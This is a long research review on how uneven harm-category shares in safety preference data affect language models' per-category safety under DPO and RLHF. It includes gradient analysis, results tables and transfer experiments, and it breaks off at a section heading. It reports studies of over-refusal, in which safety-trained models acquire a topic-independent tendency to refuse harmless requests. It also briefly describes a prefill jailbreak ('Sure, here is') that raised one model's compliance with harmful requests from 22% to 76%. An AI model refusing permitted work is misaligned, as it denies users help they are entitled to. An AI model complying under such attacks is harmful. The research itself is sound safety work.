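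How fast a category is learned also depends on the factor ‖*g_r*‖² in front of its effective share, which differs between categories. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), the same two researchers gave every trait 500 statements that fit it and 500 that did not. The model still learned a trait faster when the two groups of statements were further apart in its representations, and when it was trained on two traits together, it learned the one with the clearer contrast faster.

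*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of an update to a reward model depends on the model's error and on how differently it represents the two answers. Two answers that differ in one decisive detail produce a small update, even when the model ranks them wrongly, while a refusal paired with a detailed harmful answer produces a large one. A rare category made up of subtle comparisons would then produce fewer and smaller updates, especially in data where many chosen answers are merely the less harmful of two bad ones.

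### How DPO partly corrects the imbalance

So far the weights have been fixed shares. In DPO they shift during training, as the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived makes clear:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

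The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) sets the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is 0, and about 0.047 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs that the model has learned contribute little to the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

Suppose the common 95% of pairs have reached a margin of 3 while the rare 5% are still at 0. The rare pairs' share of the total weight is then

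$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.047} \approx 0.36$$

If rare pairs have learned nothing, their share of the weight is seven times their share of the data. That assumption is a little extreme. If each category learned only from its own pairs, at equal difficulty and a constant learning rate, the rare pairs would have a margin of about 0.5 at the same point in training, and about 29% of the weight.

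This correction mainly slows the common category. The rare pairs' share of the gradient rises only because the common pairs' contribution shrinks, while their own contribution does not grow. In the same simple model, the rare category needs 19 times as many steps as the common one to reach a margin of 3, which matches the ratio of their shares. By then, the common category's margin would be about 6, instead of the roughly 210 it would have reached at its initial speed. Optimisers such as Adam, which compensate for the overall size of gradients, may turn some of the common pairs' fading into larger steps for the rare ones. When transfer is positive, fading also hurts the rare category, because common pairs that drop out stop helping it.

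### What gets in the way

Training may end before rare pairs gain much of the total weight. Im and Li's guarantees cover the stage at which no training pair's margin has passed about 1.1, and they argue that such short training is closer to practice than training until the loss is near zero. At a margin of 1.1, a common pair still has a weight of 0.25, so the rare 5% could have at most 9.5% of the total. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, tried longer training on a 7-billion-parameter model that was weak on adult content, but the safety gains often levelled off. Loosening the penalty for diverging from the reference model improved safety much more, but tended to make the model less helpful.

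The penalty matters because the margin measures progress since the start of training, not whether the model now prefers the safe answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the exact condition for that preference to switch. Suppose the reference model assigns the harmful answer a log-probability 30 higher than the refusal's. With β = 0.1, the trained model favours the refusal only once the margin reaches 3, when the pair's weight has dropped to 0.047. With a looser penalty of β = 0.01, the switch comes at a margin of 0.3, when the weight is still 0.43. A rare category that the reference model handles badly could therefore lose most of its weight before the model's preference changes.

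Labelling errors are a further obstacle, because the weighting treats a mislabelled pair like one the model has yet to learn. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that DPO probably makes strong updates on mislabelled pairs for this reason. In the example above, suppose 5% of the common pairs have flipped labels and sit at a margin of −3. They would take 40% of the total weight, and the rare category's share would fall from 36% to 22%. Updates from flipped and correct pairs partly cancel, so the average step is affected less than these figures suggest, but individual steps become noisier.

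Rare categories also have fewer pairs over which labeling errors can average out. Im and Li (2025) proved in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that, under their assumptions, DPO tolerates a rate of flipped labels up to one half minus a term proportional to √(log *N* / *N*), where *N* is the number of examples. That term is about 3.5 times as large for 100 examples as for 2,000.

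There is also some direct evidence against relying on the correction. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed the DPO loss so that pairs the model ranks wrongly count for less. On general chat tests with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this worked slightly better than ordinary DPO, while giving those pairs extra weight worked worse. These were not safety tests, and the training data may have contained many ambiguous pairs. Still, a rare category can gain weight without the model learning much from it.

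### Two places where imbalance enters RLHF

DPO uses one set of pairs for everything. In RLHF, the prompts for reinforcement learning need not come from the pairs that trained the reward model, so they have their own shares, *q_k*:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_k q_k\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in k,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,h(x,y)\right]$$

The reward model is *r_φ*, and the expectation averages over category *k*'s prompts and the language model's own answers to them. The term β*h* is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, with *h* defined as in the DPO loss. Having too few preference pairs in a category makes *r_φ* less accurate on it. When *q_k* is small, reinforcement learning seldom trains the language model on that category, however accurate the reward is.

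In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The models had up to 3 billion parameters, and their training labels came from a larger reward model instead of people. They improved with four times as much data, but not with four passes over the same data. If training on other categories did not help with a rare one, a category that made up 5% of the data would reach 2,000 comparisons only in a dataset of about 40,000. These were GPT-3-era models, and newer ones may well need fewer examples.

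Above the threshold, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is a budget for how far the model may move from its starting point. They fitted this law to reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and did not study separate categories. If the law held within each category and *K* were large enough, a category with 500 comparisons would gain about 76% as much as one with 50,000, and doubling the 500 comparisons would increase its gain by only about 5%.

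The same law implies that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which gives about 6 and 11 units for those two categories. A developer who sets one budget to suit the common category could therefore optimize the model too far on the rare one, so that it gives answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not.

Rewards may also be on different scales in different categories, because the reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) argues that this can steer training towards whichever category scores higher. A constant bonus for one category shouldn't affect the final result, since Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a term that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. But if the gap between good and bad answers is smaller in one category, the penalty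 can outweigh it more easily.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that a reward model that ranks a bad answer above a good one may do no harm if the model being trained rarely gives the bad answer, or if the bad answer scores below that model's current average. A model that already declines nearly all requests about a rare harm could therefore stay safe when trained with a poor reward model.

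*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment with agents in simulated environments, not language models. One group of users supplied ten times as much preference data as each of the others. When the learned reward dominated training, the agents stayed safe on all tasks but performed well only on the tasks that suited the majority. This fits the idea that training on imbalanced data preserves the preferences that groups share but loses those specific to small groups.

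Developers can set the prompt mix separately. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection built its reinforcement-learning tasks for safety from all the harm categories in its policy, and a judge model scores the answers. Covering every category ensures that no *q_k* is zero, though it does not make the categories' shares equal.

### Predictions that data can test

The most direct test is to remove one category's pairs, retrain, and measure the harmful response rate on that category. If *t* is near 0, the model should do about as badly as it did before safety training. If *t* is near 0.9, it should do almost as well as with the pairs included. If transfer is weak, categories with larger shares should also be safer, other things being equal, whereas if it is strong, there should be little or no relationship between a category's share and its safety.

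If transfer is negative, adding common pairs while keeping the number of rare pairs fixed should raise the harmful response rate on the rare category, and adding a few rare pairs should then have an unusually large effect.

Longer training can show whether a category lags only because its share of the data is small. If so, its margins on new pairs should keep rising after those of common categories have levelled off. A gap that persists with more training suggests faulty labels, a poor reference model, or a harm that is harder to learn. If some harms are harder to learn, their categories should remain weaker even when all categories have equal shares.

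For RLHF, researchers can test the reward model on new pairs from each category before they look at the language model. If the reward model ranks the pairs well but the language model still answers harmfully, adding prompts from that category to reinforcement learning should help. If the reward model ranks the pairs at close to chance accuracy, more prompts would only train the language model further on unreliable scores.

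## Per-category safety compared with training share

If safety training on one harm does little for other harms, the categories with the most training data should be the safest. Testing this requires a dataset with known category shares and a model that learned its safety from that dataset alone. Kumar and colleagues came close to having both. They trained abliterated versions of three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5) on their cleaned preference pairs. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the requests in each of three test sets. After standard DPO, the average rate of harmful answers across the test sets was 22% for Llama 3, 38% for Qwen3 and 10% for Yi-1.5.

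### Three models trained on the same mix

GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into the same categories, so each category's share of the training data can be compared with its harmful response rate. The rates combine all three models.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful response rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
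| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% |
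| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The seven rare categories together had a harmful response rate of 29.7%, against 16.5% for all other prompts. The second figure includes the leftover category of prompts that were not clearly harmful, which had the highest harmful response rate of any category. Without it, the rate for the common categories is 13.8%, less than half the rate for the rare ones.

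Two categories do not fit the pattern. Child sexual abuse had the smallest share of the training data, 0.9%, yet the models gave no harmful answers in that category. Illegal activity had 26.1% of the data, but the models gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time, slightly more often than for adult sexual content, which had a twelfth as many prompts.

Across the eleven named categories, Spearman's rank correlation between training share and safety is about 0.34. This value is calculated from Kumar and colleagues' figures, as they did not report a correlation. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two orderings of the same items are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eleven categories in random order would produce a value at least as far from zero as 0.34 about three times in ten, so this is weak evidence for any relationship.

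Leaving out child sexual abuse raises the correlation to about 0.78. Chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero less than 1% of the time, but this calculation assumes that nobody chose the categories after seeing the results. Leaving out the category that most contradicts a hypothesis will nearly always make the hypothesis look better.

However, independent evidence supports treating child sexual abuse as a special case. Xie and colleagues found that, across 56 models from many developers, child-related crimes were among the three categories refused most often. These requests seem easy to refuse, perhaps because they are rarely ambiguous. The abliterated models may have kept some of their original refusals in this category. Kumar and colleagues report harmful response rates by category only for the trained models, so it is unclear how much of the 0.0% came from DPO. Alternatively,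 training on violence and other crimes may have carried over to this category. If so, the category would be evidence against the importance of training share, and leaving it out would be a mistake.

### Small samples and contested categories

Only about 23 of the roughly 1,300 prompts in the three test sets concern child sexual abuse. None of them got a harmful answer, which is enough to rule out the rate of harmful answers typical of rare categories. If the true rate were 30%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 23 independent prompts would be well under one in a thousand.

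The rankings of political campaigning, adult content, privacy and professional advice are less certain because each category has only about 40 to 50 test prompts. With so few prompts, a measured rate of 43% could easily be off by seven points or more. The three models also probably answer the same prompt similarly, so combining them does not triple the amount of information. Adult content and illegal activity are only 2.3 points apart and could well swap places on a different set of prompts.

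Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice have the highest rates of the named categories, and people disagree most about whether a model should refuse these requests. For example, a model that explains how to contest a parking fine has arguably done nothing wrong. Removing both categories reduces the correlation from 0.34 to about 0.12. With child sexual abuse excluded from both calculations, the correlation falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. The difference in pooled rates is more robust. Without the two categories, the rare group's rate is 26.7%, still nearly twice the common group's 13.8%. Fraud, economic harm and malware account for most of what remains, and few people would want a model to help with those.

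Illegal activity is so broad that its large share of the training data may be misleading. Its roughly 1,900 training pairs could include many examples of theft and drug dealing but almost none of, say, wildlife smuggling. If so, the category would behave like a collection of small categories, and its rate of 21.6% would be less of an exception. Kumar and colleagues do not divide it further, so this is a guess.

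Differences between the three models also make the pooled category rates harder to interpret. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful commands, Qwen3 answered 45.9% of requests harmfully after DPO, compared with 15.6% for Llama 3 and 2.1% for Yi-1.5. Qwen3 therefore gave nearly three quarters of the harmful answers on that test. If it has its own weaknesses, the pooled rates will partly reflect them. The category results would be more convincing if each model were weak in the same categories.

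A curriculum method that presented the same pairs in order of difficulty cut the rate for the rare categories from 29.7% to 7.5%. So a small share of the data did not set a fixed limit on safety in those categories.

More data did not guarantee a safer model either. Kumar and colleagues also trained on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, chosen to share no prompts with their own set, which was about a quarter of the size. After standard DPO on the BeaverTails pairs, the average harmful response rate was 72% for Llama 3 and 59% for Qwen3, compared with 22% and 38% after training on the smaller set. The BeaverTails pairs came from only 4,617 prompts, and models trained on them ranked held-out pairs correctly just over 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for the smaller set. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails labels were noisier.

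### A weak category that was not rare

Tran and colleagues studied a case in which scarce training data was an unlikely cause of uneven safety across categories. They examined four models, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca. Three were the versions of Safe RLHF that its developers released after successive rounds of data collection and training. Safe RLHF trains separate models to score helpfulness and safety, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while keeping safety above a set level. The fourth model was trained with SACPO, which applies DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety.

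Tran and colleagues tested the models on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts sorted into 66 detailed categories. They drew 68 prompts at random from each category, 4,488 in total, and reported the results for 16 broader categories. Two automated judges, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, which SALAD-Bench's creators developed, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of the starting model. The helpfulness win rate is the share of these comparisons that a model won, so the starting model's score is 50%.

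| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe on adult content (MD-Judge) | Unsafe on adult content (Llama Guard 3) | Unsafe on the worst other category (MD-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 70.1% | 48.0% | 77.2% |
| Safe RLHF, version 1 | 59.7% | 46.1% | 23.5% | 28.7% |
| Safe RLHF, version 2 | 40.3% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Safe RLHF, version 3 | 58.5% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
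| SACPO | 68.2% | 44.1% | 21.1% | 11.8% |
| Tran and colleagues' model | 67.1% | 23.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% |

Both judges rated adult content the weakest category in every safety-trained model. The scores are consistent with about 200 adult-content prompts, enough that the gaps of 17 to 32 points between this category and the next worst can't be due to chance. Only the second version of Safe RLHF came close to being safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the model it started from.

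The weakness in adult content would have been hard to predict from the starting model's ratings, since MD-Judge rated that model less safe in four other categories, including privacy. The first version of Safe RLHF reduced the share of unsafe answers from 77.2% to 11.0% in privacy, but only from 70.1% to 46.1% in adult content.

Tran and colleagues then looked for a cause in PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference dataset. It had about as many examples of adult content as of other harms. They also ran MD-Judge on both answers in every pair to check whether the chosen answer was the safer one. The share of adult-content pairs that passed this check was not unusually low. They concluded that some categories may be harder to align, or that training on one category may influence another.

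Their quality check does not show whether the chosen answers were themselves safe, and Kumar and colleagues judged most of the chosen answers in their copy of the dataset unsafe. If unsafe chosen answers were especially common in adult content, that category could have had enough pairs, labelled in the right order, but few examples of a safe reply.

The judges' estimates of the problem's size also differ. MD-Judge rated 37.7% of the third Safe RLHF model's adult-content answers unsafe, while Llama Guard 3 rated only 7.4% unsafe. Some of the test questions are borderline. One asks how the model feels about being tied up and dominated, and several models' first-person replies described the experience as exciting while stressing trust and consent. A company building a children's tutor would surely object to such replies, but another developer might allow them. The category's last place in both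 rankings is therefore more certain than any particular failure rate.

### What it cost to fix the weak category

Tran and colleagues tried to improve safety in the category by training their own models with SACPO's two-step method. Loosening the penalty for diverging from the reference model worked best, but it made the models less helpful and, when combined with long training, sometimes made them produce garbled text.

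They also cleaned the data by removing pairs in which MD-Judge gave the rejected answer a probability of being safe at least 0.25 higher than the chosen answer's. Removing these 577 of 26,872 pairs (2.1%) made the models clearly safer on adult content under otherwise identical settings. The extra weight that DPO gives to mislabelled pairs may partly explain why such a small change had a large effect.

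Cleaning did not remove the trade-off, though. When the researchers plotted safety against helpfulness for many training settings, the models trained on cleaned data mostly fell along the same curve as the others, so they were about as helpful at a given level of safety. Deleting the bad pairs had much the same result as training harder on the original dataset.

To find out why helpfulness suffered, the researchers gave the models prompts made of random words. For each position in the answer, they compared the models' scores for possible next words before and after safety training. The scores for words such as "no", "cannot", "sorry" and "unfortunately" had risen much more than those for other words, even though the prompts contained nothing to refuse. The shift was stronger in models trained with a looser penalty. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples with answers that began with such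 words did not eliminate the shift.

Their correction, token-level safety-debiased inference, needs no further training. For each of the first 20 positions, it averages the shift over 500 random prompt-and-answer pairs, then subtracts that average when the model writes an answer. This leaves mainly the part of the shift that depends on the prompt. In the model shown in the table, the correction raised the helpfulness win rate from 59% to 67% while safety stayed high. Models that had become very unhelpful improved less, since some still gave useless answers after the refusal words had gone.

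The correction recovered some of the helpfulness lost in making the model safer, but adult content remained far less safe than the other categories. MD-Judge rated 23.5% of answers in that category unsafe, compared with 3.3% in the next worst. The random prompts also showed that part of what these models learned was a general tendency to refuse, regardless of topic. This tendency could make a model safer on harms that are rare in its training data, but it would also contribute to over-refusal.

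### Models that already had safety training

The results so far come from models that started with little or no safety training. Kumar and colleagues also ran standard DPO on the ordinary releases of their three models, which their developers had already safety-trained. They trained each model once, on the same preference pairs as before.

| Model | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
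| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.2% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Yi-1.5 (9B) | 0.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

On two of the three tests, the categories can differ very little. The developers' own training seems to have made up for most of what Kumar and colleagues' data lacked. A small company that adds a few thousand preference pairs to an already safe model should therefore not expect the 30-to-40% failure rates that some rare categories had in the earlier experiment.

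SORRY-Bench is the exception, with 22 to 29 harmful answers to its 440 prompts. Kumar and colleagues do not say which categories these fell in, so the failures could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few categories. Each category has ten prompts, so a model that answered harmfully to every prompt in three categories, and to none elsewhere, would have a rate of 6.8%.

Studies also define failure differently. Xie and colleagues found that the ordinary release of Llama 3 complied with 22% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, compared with 6.7% in the table. The extra DPO training may explain some of the difference. But Xie and colleagues counted any substantial help with a request as compliance, including requests for legal or medical advice, whereas Kumar and colleagues' judge checked for dangerous, hateful, sexually explicit or harassing content. That judge would pass many answers that count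 as compliance in SORRY-Bench.

Low failure rates on plain requests may also hide shallow refusals that an attack could bypass. When Xie and colleagues forced Llama 3's answers to begin with "Sure, here is", its compliance rate rose from 22% to 76%. Testing each category with and without such an attack would show whether rare harms have weaker protection, though researchers would first need many more than ten prompts per category.

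### Which requests deployed models refuse

Xie and colleagues' results for 56 models from 2023 and 2024 show that refusals varied widely by category. On average, the models complied with 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but with 74% to 80% of requests for legal advice and for texts promoting a religion or an ethical belief. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused every request, so models of that time could learn to refuse requests in almost any of these categories.

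Training share alone seems to explain this ranking poorly. Child abuse and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in Anthropic's red-team conversations, yet they are near the top of the list of refusals. Other developers may have had very different data. A few clear examples may also be enough for a harm that almost everyone agrees about.

Company policy explains some of the differences much better. GPT-4o complied with most requests for advice on adult topics but refused every request for sexually explicit writing. Many taxonomies would put both under adult content. The model's behaviour matched OpenAI's published guidelines at the time, which allowed discussion of sexual topics and prohibited erotica. Earlier GPT models had refused most requests of both kinds. OpenAI had changed what it allowed, but a researcher who saw only the overall rise in compliance might conclude that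 the company had neglected adult content in safety training.

Compliance could also change quickly between releases. Three versions of GPT-3.5 released within about seven months complied with 27%, 11% and 16% of the prompts. Compliance fell from 33% to 7% across Google's Gemini models, but rose from 12% in the largest Llama 2 model to 35% in the largest Llama 3 model. Xie and colleagues suggest that these shifts reflect developers' changing priorities.

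Xie and colleagues compared compliance rates across models and found that a model that was strict about one category was usually strict about others too. Medical and legal advice were the main exceptions, and their correlations with every other category were below 0.5. The overall pattern could mean that safety training on one harm carries over to others, but a cautious developer could also produce it by collecting plenty of data on every harm.

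### GPT-5 and o3

Companies can make cleaner comparisons than outsiders because they control both the training and the testing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI had mainly trained o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse. It rewarded GPT-5 for giving the most helpful answer that stayed within the rules. The reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer with a serious violation received no reward, however helpful it was.

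The researchers tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 was safer in all four harm categories. The gains were about 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intentions and 10 points on openly malicious ones. Among malicious prompts, the improvement was strongest for illicit activity, erotic content and hate, and least clear for sensitive information.

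Illicit activity made up 67% of the test prompts, hate 14%, and sensitive information and erotic content just under 10% each. The mix presumably reflects what people ask ChatGPT about, so it is more useful for estimating total harm than for finding a weak category.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in more than safety training, including in architecture and general ability. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second, more closely matched pair of models. The two models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and shared the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Only the method of safety training was supposed to differ.

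Even so, safety changed by different amounts across categories. The new method improved safety most on illicit requests with unclear intentions and on malicious requests involving hate, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help. A model can evidently become safer in one category and less safe in another with the same amount of safety training. Someone who compared only the published scores might have attributed those differences to the training mix.

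Two categories with the same harmful response rate may pose quite different dangers, because unsafe answers vary in severity. Yuan and colleagues thought the extra failures on malicious illicit requests were probably mild, because unsafe answers from the new method were generally less serious. In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

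### Category scores in 2026

By 2026, models were scoring so well on OpenAI's standard category tests that the company introduced harder test conversations, according to its system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested the model without the filters that protect users in practice, so the scores reflect the model's own behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations. In a separate test with images, its score for hate was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

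OpenAI added protections for teenagers in six areas to the model's post-training, then tested its behaviour towards users under 18 in each area. Some areas improved much more than others, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The model may have learned these areas more easily, had more room to improve in them, or received more training on them.

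Safety in a single category, such as cybersecurity, can change greatly between two models. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques with making the model more robust. OpenAI had a strong reason to work on this area because GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

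Developers look for weak categories and try to fix them, which makes it hard to learn about imbalance from deployed models. Suppose a company finds that its model often helps with malware, and triples its malware data in response. The model improves but is still somewhat weaker on malware than on other harms. An outsider who could see the new dataset would find a large share of malware data alongside a poor malware safety score, and might wrongly conclude that the extra data had done nothing or even made the model less safe.

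Outsiders usually can't see the dataset. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes the model's training data only in general terms, as diverse and filtered. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure connected with the European Union's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of data used. To study category imbalance, researchers would need the number of safety-training examples for each harm, using the same categories as the test scores. They would also need these counts for at least two versions of a model that were otherwise nearly the same.

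## Experiments on whether safety training carries over between harm categories

Researchers can test whether a harm category's rarity in the training data makes a model less safe in that category by deliberately changing the data. They can't determine this from deployed models. Ideally, they would start with two copies of a model that has had no safety training. They would train one copy on every harm category and the other on every category except one, *k*, adding extra pairs from the remaining categories so that both copies receive the same amount of data. They would then test both copies on new requests about *k*.

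The comparison needs the harmful response rate on *k* before safety training, after training without *k*, and after training with it. Together they give the share of the safety gain that carries over from other categories:

$$R_k = \frac{h_{\text{before}} - h_{\text{without}}}{h_{\text{before}} - h_{\text{with}}}$$

Suppose the model starts at 90% and falls to 10% with *k*'s own examples, but only to 30% without them. Then *R_k* is 60/80, or 75%. The second copy got most of the benefit, yet it gives three times as many harmful answers as the first. Both descriptions are true, and people who quote only one of them can sound as if they disagree about the facts. (The transfer coefficient describes a single training step, whereas *R_k* describes a finished run, so the two needn't match.)

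Overlap between categories can also spoil the comparison. A threat to shoot a colleague is both harassment and violence, so leaving such prompts in the harassment data would teach the second copy about violence. Over-refusal can inflate *R_k*, so the researchers must also test harmless requests. They should repeat the training because chance differences between runs can shift the results. No experiment described here meets all of these conditions.

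### Training on one harm instead of many

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, came closest to testing whether safety training carries over between harm categories. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to follow instructions but not to refuse any. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. For "broad" models, the 500 safety examples covered many harms, including weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. For "narrow" models, all 500 concerned either harassment or illegal activity.

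This keeps the amount of data fixed, as the ideal design requires. Del Pinal and colleagues also dealt with overlap between categories by removing prompts about weapons from the harassment set and prompts about misinformation from the illegal-activity set. They then tested the narrow models on the harms they had filtered out.

Every narrow model was much safer than the starting model, both on a general safety benchmark and on the held-out harms. In the least successful case, a model trained only on harassment, the share of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points. The starting model's share was above 90%, so more than a third of the trained model's answers were still harmful. The broad models were safer than their narrow counterparts, so adding examples of other harms helped further.

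This is a harsh test of the effects of category imbalance. A real dataset that lacked weapons prompts would still contain dozens of other topics, some closer to weapons than harassment is, so leaving out one category should do less damage than leaving out all but one. However, the models learned by imitating good answers, and nobody has shown that training on preference pairs would carry over equally well.

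The principles used to write the safe answers also affected the results. A larger model wrote these answers by criticising and revising harmful ones according to a set of written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Del Pinal and colleagues used the same prompts with four sets of principles: one consequentialist, one based on moral duties, one based on virtues, and one requiring the AI to be subordinate to humans. Among the broad models, the one trained on virtue-based answers was the safest overall. Among the models trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one was the safest overall. Yet narrow consequentialist training carried over less well to misinformation than narrow training based on duties or virtues, even though the three broad versions had done equally well there.

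How much training on one category helps another therefore depends partly on the training answers, which a dataset's category counts don't describe. The researchers think that training draws out a character the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. To test this, they asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Even the narrow models mostly leaned towards the ethical theory behind their training answers, although the subordinate models did so less clearly. A habit of refusing can't explain this by itself, but the models might have learned to repeat the kind of reasons found in their training answers.

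### Direct harm, bias and robots

A second experiment used models that handle images as well as text. Many of these models can answer a question by marking a place in a picture with a point or a box, an ability called visual grounding. This matters for safety because a robot or software agent may act on the marked location without anyone looking at it. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked models the same harmful questions twice, once for a written answer and once for a location.

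The questions covered three kinds of harm. Direct-harm questions paired a harmless picture with a harmful aim, such as finding the part of a room where someone could inject drugs unseen by staff. Social-bias questions asked which person in a picture fitted a stereotype. Situational-safety questions asked, for example, which object a robot could place on a conveyor belt so that it would fall off and injure someone.

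The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model whose developers had already given it safety training. It refused most direct-harm and bias questions that asked for text, but very few that asked for a location. Shayegani and colleagues then trained it on refusals from one domain or from both, along with harmless requests it should answer and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. The table shows how often each version refused harmful requests for a location, so higher numbers are safer.

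| Training data | Refusal examples | Direct harm | Social bias | Situational safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct harm only | 70 | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| Social bias only | 50 | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| Both | 120 | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

Training on direct harm alone produced 75% of the gain on social bias that training on both domains did, and training on bias alone produced 79% of the gain on direct harm. These are large effects for 50 to 70 refusals. But models with no training on the tested domain still failed to refuse 26.6% of bias requests and 21.5% of direct-harm requests, about four and six times the rates after training on both (7.2% and 3.5%).

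Both versions over-refused somewhat, but far too little to explain the carry-over. The version trained only on direct harm refused 3.3% of harmless location requests involving bias topics, and the version trained only on bias refused 4.0% of harmless requests from the direct-harm set. On a separate test of innocent requests that look risky, both versions refused 26.3%, up from 15.3% before training.

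Another run shows why this check is necessary. Shayegani and colleagues left out the harmless examples that taught the model when to comply. The model then refused every situational-safety request for a location, although it had never trained on that domain. It also refused every harmless bias request and 68% of the harmless direct-harm ones. Without the results on harmless requests, the run would have looked like perfect transfer.

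No version was trained on situational safety, so its column is the hardest to interpret. Bias training raised refusals in this category to only 25.6%, while direct-harm training raised them to 82.9%, probably because hurting someone with a robot has more in common with direct harm than with stereotyping. If so, a model's safety in a rare category may depend on whether any common category resembles it.

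Surprisingly, training on both domains did worse here than training on direct harm alone. Adding the bias data lowered refusals of location requests by 14 points and refusals of text requests from 89.0% to 79.9%. With 164 test questions, 14 points is 23 answers, which is more than chance variation in the test questions would normally produce. Chance differences between training runs might explain the drop. It could also be negative transfer, or the 600 harmless examples included with the bias refusals may have taught the model to comply more often. The researchers write that neither single-domain run matches the coverage of training on both, which is true for the two training domains but not for this one.

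Transfer also varied within situational safety. After training on both domains, the model refused 97.2% of location requests that would harm a person, but only 59.0% of those that would damage the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property. The original model showed a similar pattern in text, refusing 91.7%, 28.2% and 40.0%. Training seems to have worked best on the type of harm the model already refused most often, although the model also improved on the other two.

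The experiment's main limitation is that Qwen3-VL-8B had already learned to refuse many harmful requests in text. The new training may have taught it mainly that it could refuse requests for locations too, while its earlier safety training supplied much of the knowledge about which ones to refuse. The scores of 73.4% and 78.5% are therefore weak evidence about a category that no stage of safety training has covered. The amount of data also differed between runs, but this probably mattered less, since 70 refusals about direct harm worked almost as well on direct harm as the full 120.

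### When the form of the request changes

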